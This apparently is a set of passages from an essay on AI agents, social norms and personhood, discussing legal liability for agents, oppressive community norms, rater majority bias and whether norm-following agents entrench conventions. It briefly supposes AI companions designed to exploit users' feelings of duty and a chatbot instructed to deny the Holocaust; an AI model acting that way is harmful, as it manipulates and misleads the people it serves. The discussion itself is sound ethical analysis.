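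Personhood can also be granted mainly to protect something. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it, and doesn't claim that it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades talking to an AI system trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel a similar duty towards it. That might also make them easier to exploit, and Leibo and colleagues warn that companies could design AI companions to take advantage of such feelings.

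This kind of liability can be useful even if the agent has no stake in the outcome. Selling a ship, for example, raises money to pay the victims, even though a ship can't learn from the penalty. The danger is that a company could give its riskiest work to an agent with hardly any money and let the victims sue the agent. Personhood suits agents whose owners nobody can find, but where there is an owner, the law would need to keep that owner liable as well.

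### Whose norms?

An agent that fits perfectly into an unjust community will act unjustly. Foot binding was a well-enforced norm, and a helpful agent in a family that practised it might have helped them find someone to bind their daughters' feet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that oppressive norms can also shape what people want, so asking the daughters might not have revealed the problem. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can sustain bad behaviour, and give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Their design lets the base model's provider forbid this, but they see no single answer to when a powerful company should overrule a community.

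Majorities can impose harmful norms even where everyone has a say. If only 10 raters in 100 recognise a remark as an antisemitic trope, a model trained on the majority vote will learn to treat the remark as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a remark would hurt, who also tend to know more about its effects. Somebody then has to decide who those people are, but that seems a smaller problem than ignoring them. The freedom to move to another community offers less protection, because a pupil or an employee may have no choice about which assistant to use.

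Agents that follow norms could also make those norms harder to change. In the model where people remember three encounters, a committed minority of about 11 per cent is enough to replace a convention. But if a fifth of the population were agents that never departed from the old convention, a committed minority smaller than that could not win a majority for the new one. Agents that kept learning from recent encounters would not add this resistance, because they would change along with everyone else. This is a good reason to want systems that keep learning, as Leibo and colleagues do, despite the risk of another Tay.

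Leibo and colleagues reply that norms can also drive reform, because people often appeal to norms they already hold when they demand change. Rosa Parks broke a rule in public to weaken support for it. An agent that merely complied would never do that, but few people would want software that broke laws it objected to. Agents can more safely help reformers in ordinary ways, such as explaining how to challenge a law or organise a petition.

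Some limits should presumably hold whatever a community thinks. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view means "anything goes". They point to widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, and to the procedures that let different communities live together, but they defend these as tools for coexistence rather than timeless truths. Developers could build the same prohibition into an agent on either view, but the choice of view affects who gets to write it. If these limits are political decisions, a company can't justify them just by saying it has found the right values, and the people who will live under them have a claim to take part in making them.
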